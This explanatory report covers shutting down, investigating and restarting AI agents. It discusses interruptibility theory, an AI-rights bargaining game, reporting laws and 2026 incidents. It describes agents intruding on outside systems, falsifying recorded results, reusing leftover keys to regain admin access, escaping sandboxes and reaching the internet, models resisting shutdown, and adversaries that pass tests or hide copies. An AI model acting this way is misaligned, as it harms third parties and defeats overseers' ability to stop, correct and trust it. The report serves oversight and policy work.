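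"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Suppose it earns 0.6 for sorting and 1 for carrying a box in. It rains half the time, and when it rains somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for an outdoor trip therefore falls to 0.5, which gives the robot an unintended reason to stay indoors. A more capable system might learn to disable its shutdown button instead.

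Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, rather than as an event in the world around it. The robot then has to learn as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, and whether it does so depends on the learning method.

Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming the robot will choose the best available action next. The estimate stays the same when somebody forces the robot to do something else, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible.

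Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next, even if that action is forced, so interruptions affect what the robot learns. A small change fixes this by using an action that the robot would have chosen for itself.

The guarantee holds only in the long run, and it requires people to interrupt less often at first so that the robot can explore enough. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any predictable environment a computer could simulate.

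*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls a closely related approach "ignorance", because the system acts as if the interruption were certain not to happen. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot takes possible interruption into account and has an incentive to allow it. A practical advantage of ignorance is that the system doesn't need to rely on the operator's judgement, so even frequent mistaken stops wouldn't teach it to avoid the operator.

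Safe interruptibility is a much weaker property than corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers have specified the reward correctly, which is often not true in an emergency. They also leave open whether every learning method can be safely interruptible, and name policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly, as a doubtful case. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models is of this type. A language model can also infer from general knowledge that a shutdown would end its task, even if it has never experienced one.

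When an interruption is planned, such as stopping a robot every night at 2 a.m., people want the system to prepare by leaving its work in good order. Orseau and Armstrong think this may require a completely different solution. Advance notice would let the hospital's supply agents finish or hand over urgent orders. But a system that overreaches could use the same notice to find a way round the stop, so notice suits maintenance better than emergencies.

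### Legal rights as a reason to avoid conflict

The proposals so far change how the system works, but *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes changing its legal position. It covers future AI systems that have goals people don't want, can anticipate what people will do, and are strong enough that they might escape human control but can't be sure of winning a conflict.

Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property. The developer could delete or retrain it at any time, and would have good reason to replace it with one whose goals were closer to the developer's. The AI system would therefore have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone, and a human "attack" includes shutting the system down or retraining it. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

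| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. If they left each other alone, each would get 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

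Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down or deleted would be an unreliable way to keep the peace between humans and AIs. When they add this right to their game, humans still make the AIs work for them, and the AIs get a higher payoff from obeying (1,500) than from attacking (1,000). This peace is fragile because if humans became more generous and left the AIs alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by keeping the peace. Humans also couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems became more capable.

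Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. These rights would allow many small bargains, such as trading computing power for a new medicine. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, and an attack would end all future trade. The rights wouldn't make a peace treaty enforceable, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack.

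Suppose we extend their first game so that trade adds an amount T to each side's payoff, but only if neither attacks. If T is more than 2,000, an AI that expects humans to be peaceful does better by staying peaceful, since 3,000 + T is more than 5,000. But an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. In this version, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side still has to believe that the other will keep the peace.

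Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights would not prevent every conflict, and that different payoffs would produce a different game. Their argument also requires people to have something AIs would want to buy. They expect this to last longer than many people think, because even an AI that is better than humans at everything might gain by leaving some work to them and concentrating on what it does best.

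Rights can have limits, so giving them to AI systems wouldn't necessarily stop people from shutting down dangerous ones, though opponents of AI rights fear it would. Governments can imprison people after a fair process, for example, even though people have many rights. In an AI emergency, however, the review would have to come after the shutdown. If an AI system owned the computers it ran on, responders who disconnected them might have to compensate it or defend themselves in court. A law that granted such property rights would need an exception for emergencies.

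A more basic objection is that the proposal doesn't address most non-hostile incidents. Bargains, like threats, can't prevent an accident that no system chose, and the right to own property would not have given OpenAI's agents the passing mark they were trying to get. Salib and Goldstein say present systems are too weak to need such an arrangement, because people can still reliably control them. Their proposal is best understood as a way to prevent some future adversarial incidents, and the game is no more evidence about present systems than the off-switch game is.

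### What developers have promised

Some developers already instruct their models to accept correction. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. OpenAI told models in its 2025 Model Spec not to adopt self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own. These documents describe the behaviour developers want, but they can't guarantee it. Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, although unclear instructions partly explain this.

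Developers can also make promises to their models. According to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, Anthropic announced on 4 November 2025 that it would keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it will also write a report and interview the model about its development and use. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

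Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. The company still listed the commitment in August 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives several reasons for the commitment, including risks to safety and model welfare.

The safety benefit of preserving a model's weights is plausible but unproven. A model that behaves as though its own survival matters has less reason to resist a reversible retirement than a deletion. Preservation would help much less with an overreaching agent that only wants to finish its task, because storing the weights doesn't complete the task. Investigators may still need the weights, which the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also preserve.

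### Whether cooperation can replace containment

For now, the system's cooperation can only supplement containment. A plan that relied on the model to stop itself would have worked with Anthropic's internal research model but failed with Claude Opus 4.7.

Even with a cooperative system, operators also need a safe shutdown procedure and a way to know when to use it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a corrigible system as one that won't work against its operators when they already have a safe shutdown procedure ready. If a hospital can order supplies only through an agent, shutting that agent down is unsafe even if it obeys perfectly. In a cascade among many companies' agents, each agent might obey its own operator while no operator knew that it was time to order a shutdown.

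Cooperation is most useful after the external stop has taken effect. When the supply agents trip their circuit breaker, the gateway can close their connections. The engineer can then tell the agents to save their work, list the orders they have placed and name any other agents they have started. An honest answer could save hours of investigation. The engineer can check the answer against the gateway's records, and the agents are still disconnected if it is wrong.

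## Reporting, investigating and restarting

Once a developer has disconnected its agents, it has to decide whom to tell, what to save for investigators and when to run the system again. California and the European Union require reporting, but mostly only after serious harm, so their rules miss much of the overreach of 2026. Restarting is still largely the developer's decision. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in the summer of 2026 and again in September, and both pauses have ended.

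### Reporting duties

The table compares four sets of rules as they stood in December 2026. The last row covers an agent that goes beyond its task while its developer is testing it.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: rules for the most capable general-purpose models | US Congress: AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights, their theft, or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Much the same as California's | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights; the voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Any of the bill's four kinds of "covered incident" |
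| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Department of Homeland Security |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Bill, in committee on 26 November |
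| Overreach in internal testing | Only with injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | As in California | Only with serious harm or a serious breach, and research on unreleased models is largely exempt | Excluded while it counts as structured testing |

(SB 53 uses "loss of control" more loosely than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, because it doesn't require that control be very costly to regain.)

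The deception trigger in California's SB 53 comes closest to covering the Hugging Face attack, since some agents falsified the recorded results of their commands. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so OpenAI probably couldn't have relied on that exclusion. OpenAI could still have argued that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer rather than its monitoring, or that they had not materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Claude Opus 4.7's intrusion injured nobody and involved no reported deception of Anthropic, so SB 53 almost certainly wouldn't cover it.

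The European code is better suited to both incidents because it treats a serious cyberattack by a model as reportable in itself, with a first report due within five days. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This schedule allows for causes that take weeks to establish. But the exemption for research could exclude most of the July attack, because METR attributes about 95% of the agents to OpenAI's unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

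These deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer that hasn't noticed its agents' behaviour has nothing to report. In OpenAI's case, the delay came before anyone at the company knew what its agents had done. OpenAI went public the day after it linked them to the incident at Hugging Face, sooner than any of the ordinary deadlines in the table would have required.

All four reports also go to government bodies. None goes to the organisation whose systems the agent entered, although that organisation most urgently needs to know. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

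A better trigger would be any unauthorised action on an outsider's system, including during a test. The developer could send the system's owner a short notice within a day or two and explain the cause in a later report to the government. The duty should cover testers as well as developers, because AISI's agents acted against real people even though AISI had not developed the models.

### What to save before stopping or changing the system

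Investigators need four things as they stood during the incident.

- **Model version:** the exact weights and settings, so that they can run the same system again.
- **Instructions:** the developer's prompt, the task and any messages from other agents. METR found that agents on the message board received assignments from one another and may have treated these as instructions.
- **Permissions:** the tools, credentials and network access the system had, including any it obtained for itself.
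- **Logs:** commands, results, written reasoning and network traffic, with a time for each action.

OpenAI's records from July fell short on the last of these. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset.

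Containment can destroy this evidence. Reinstalling a machine's software erases whatever the agent left there, and deleting stolen files removes the proof of what it took. But copying everything first gives the agent more time to act, and OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets between the July alert and the start of the shutdown.

Responders can usually stop most of the harm without losing evidence by closing the agent's connections from outside its machine. This leaves the machine's memory intact, so they can copy it before they wipe anything. If people are in danger and cutting the power is the only available measure, responders should do it and accept the loss of the memory. They will lose much less evidence if the logs already go continuously to a store that the agent can't alter.

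OpenAI followed roughly this order with the files its agents had put on an outside service, saving them before removing them. The saved files included the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two investigations. Deleting everything immediately would have ended the exposure just as well, but it might have hidden the link.

Evidence also has to be kept away from other agents. OpenAI reported that on 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access.

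OpenAI locked away the research model's weights after the July attack. This made theft or an unauthorised restart less likely, but it also meant METR couldn't run the model. A supervised rerun on an isolated machine would be riskier than leaving the model in storage, but it may be the only way to test an explanation of the model's behaviour.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, investigated the July attack at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment. On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions about topics such as the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and attempts at concealment.

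OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice because the data were incomplete. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and finished with about 1,300. They significantly revised their report as they learned more, so an investigation that ended after two days would have given a poorer account.

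To check whether the records were reasonably complete, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They found no case of an agent successfully deleting or editing a message there, though they couldn't rule it out.

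The Decoder lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. The table compares it with what the investigators had.

| Access needed | Access in the July investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incidents | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, most with small gaps |
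| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope, along with how the behaviour arose in training |

METR would also like developers to retrain models without particular parts of the data, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

The agreement also excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the intrusion had gone and whether the planned repairs would work. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model from the published account. So the investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but it wasn't designed to establish whether OpenAI could safely resume.

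### Safety investigation and blame in aviation

Some critics of these terms want AI investigators to have the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The NTSB can investigate without an airline's permission, demand records by subpoena and decide for itself what to publish. Airlines and manufacturers take part because they know the aircraft, but they can't send lawyers or insurers as representatives.

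Such an investigation is meant to prevent future accidents. International aviation rules keep it separate from any proceedings to decide blame or liability. In the United States, litigants can't use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can use the underlying facts.

Aviation also protects some reports of mistakes that didn't cause an accident. Pilots, controllers and others can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use these reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Under certain conditions, a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can also avoid a penalty for it.

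Under US law, the FBI takes over from the NTSB as lead investigator if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds that a crash may have been an intentional crime. But investigators sometimes finish without establishing a motive. The NTSB attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 to the relief first officer's actions at the controls and stated that it had not determined his reason. Egypt rejected the finding and blamed a mechanical fault. An AI investigation could likewise establish what an agent did without determining its objective.

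Protecting those who report can weaken accountability. A developer might report a dangerous pattern in confidence, carry on as before, and later cite the report as proof of good faith. People whose data an agent had copied might never find out. Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain than in aviation, because only a few companies train the most capable models, while there are many thousands of pilots.

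These are good reasons to protect people rather than companies, and to stop protecting a report from legal use once an agent has affected an outsider. An engineer who misread an alert should be able to admit it without losing their job. OpenAI would have learned more from an honest account of why staff let the 27 June run continue than from punishing them, but the company should still have to answer to Hugging Face.

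IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines call for senior managers in charge of a training run to be accountable for the response to any incident, and for this to count in their performance reviews. This gives managers a reason to prepare for incidents, but also a reason to avoid classifying an awkward event as one. Someone outside their team should therefore classify events.

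### A restart decision

Before restarting a system, an organisation should be able to meet six requirements.

1. Engineers have identified the cause and can explain how it produced the incident.
2. They have corrected the system's permissions, including any access it obtained for itself.
3. They have tested the fix in isolation, under the conditions that led to the incident.
4. The system starts with limited work, access and running time.
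5. A named person approves the restart and can refuse it.
6. Written conditions specify when the system must stop again, and who or what will stop it.

OpenAI's return to cyber testing on 7 July failed at the first requirement, because the responders hadn't understood that the agents were communicating.

OpenAI was more careful with its next restart. After discovering the link with Hugging Face, it stopped using its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. Some research continued under stricter controls. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while OpenAI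 tested the safeguards on smaller ones, and it restarted on 28 August.

Twenty-three days later, a configuration error gave an internal research model limited access to the internet. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), an agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it found a way to query a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this in less than 15 minutes, and a person soon began to review it. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run manually about two and a half hours later. If this was a top-priority alert, they took far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed.

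OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI described the restart publicly on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI doesn't plan to resume training the model that got out. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September, was a separate case, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

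Before the October restart, OpenAI gave teams of agents its code and configuration details and had them attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may exist.

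OpenAI also changed its approval procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the run.

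| Requirement | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Cause identified | Partly; OpenAI had not yet published its technical report | The configuration error, but not why models look for such openings |
| Permissions corrected | Stronger isolation and fewer standing privileges | No live internet access in frontier training |
| Fix tested in isolation | Attack tests on the research environment and smaller training runs | Agents attacked isolated copies of the infrastructure |
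| Limited operation | One kind of work at a time, with the largest run held back | Training on stored web content |
| Named approver | None in the August announcement | Several senior managers with a veto, under the new guidelines |
| Conditions for stopping again | Staff pause the activity if they can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes | The guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time |

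The August safeguards made detection much faster than in July. They were less effective at stopping the run, and a fast alert is of limited use to responders if the run doesn't stop.

October's restart is better founded because it depends less on how the models behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it restricts what the models can reach. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI hasn't specified which improvements would justify restoring wider access. OpenAI also says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which is weaker than requiring a particular person to sign off.

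Outsiders have not confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when The Straits Times reported it in October. Whoever approves a restart should want an independent check of the monitoring in particular, because the conditions for stopping again depend on that monitoring.

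### Testing a repair and testing a possible adversary

Repeated tests can provide good evidence that engineers have repaired a fault. Suppose a fault appears at random in 1% of runs, and engineers think there is a 10% chance that their repair has failed. If it has failed, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean runs, the probability that the repair has failed is

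(0.1 × 0.049)/(0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is adversarial. Such a system may recognise a test and behave well until it has more access. If it would get through all 300 runs cleanly with a probability of 90%, and a harmless system always would, the same result lowers the probability that it is adversarial only to

(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%.

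The numbers are invented, but the difference doesn't depend much on their exact values. More runs of the same test add little if the system can recognise that test.

An overreaching agent falls between the two. It may not be trying to hide anything, yet it may still behave well in every test that gives it an easy task. Its tests should therefore include the kind of obstacle that led to the incident, such as a useless search tool or a task with no permitted solution.

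If the system may be an adversary, responders need evidence that doesn't depend on its good behaviour. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices, persuade people not to remove it, or start itself again once containment relaxes. Investigators would have to account for every copy, credential and agent it had created, using records it couldn't have altered, and check the systems it had influenced. In July, OpenAI stopped models derived from its research model. The company's guidelines recommend tracking where a misaligned model has generated training data or graded other models, so that engineers can undo the effects.

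No search can prove that a hidden copy doesn't exist. If the remaining doubt is too large, the organisation can keep the model in storage and use a different one. If it restarts the model, it should limit the model's permissions so that people could still contain the damage if they had misjudged it.
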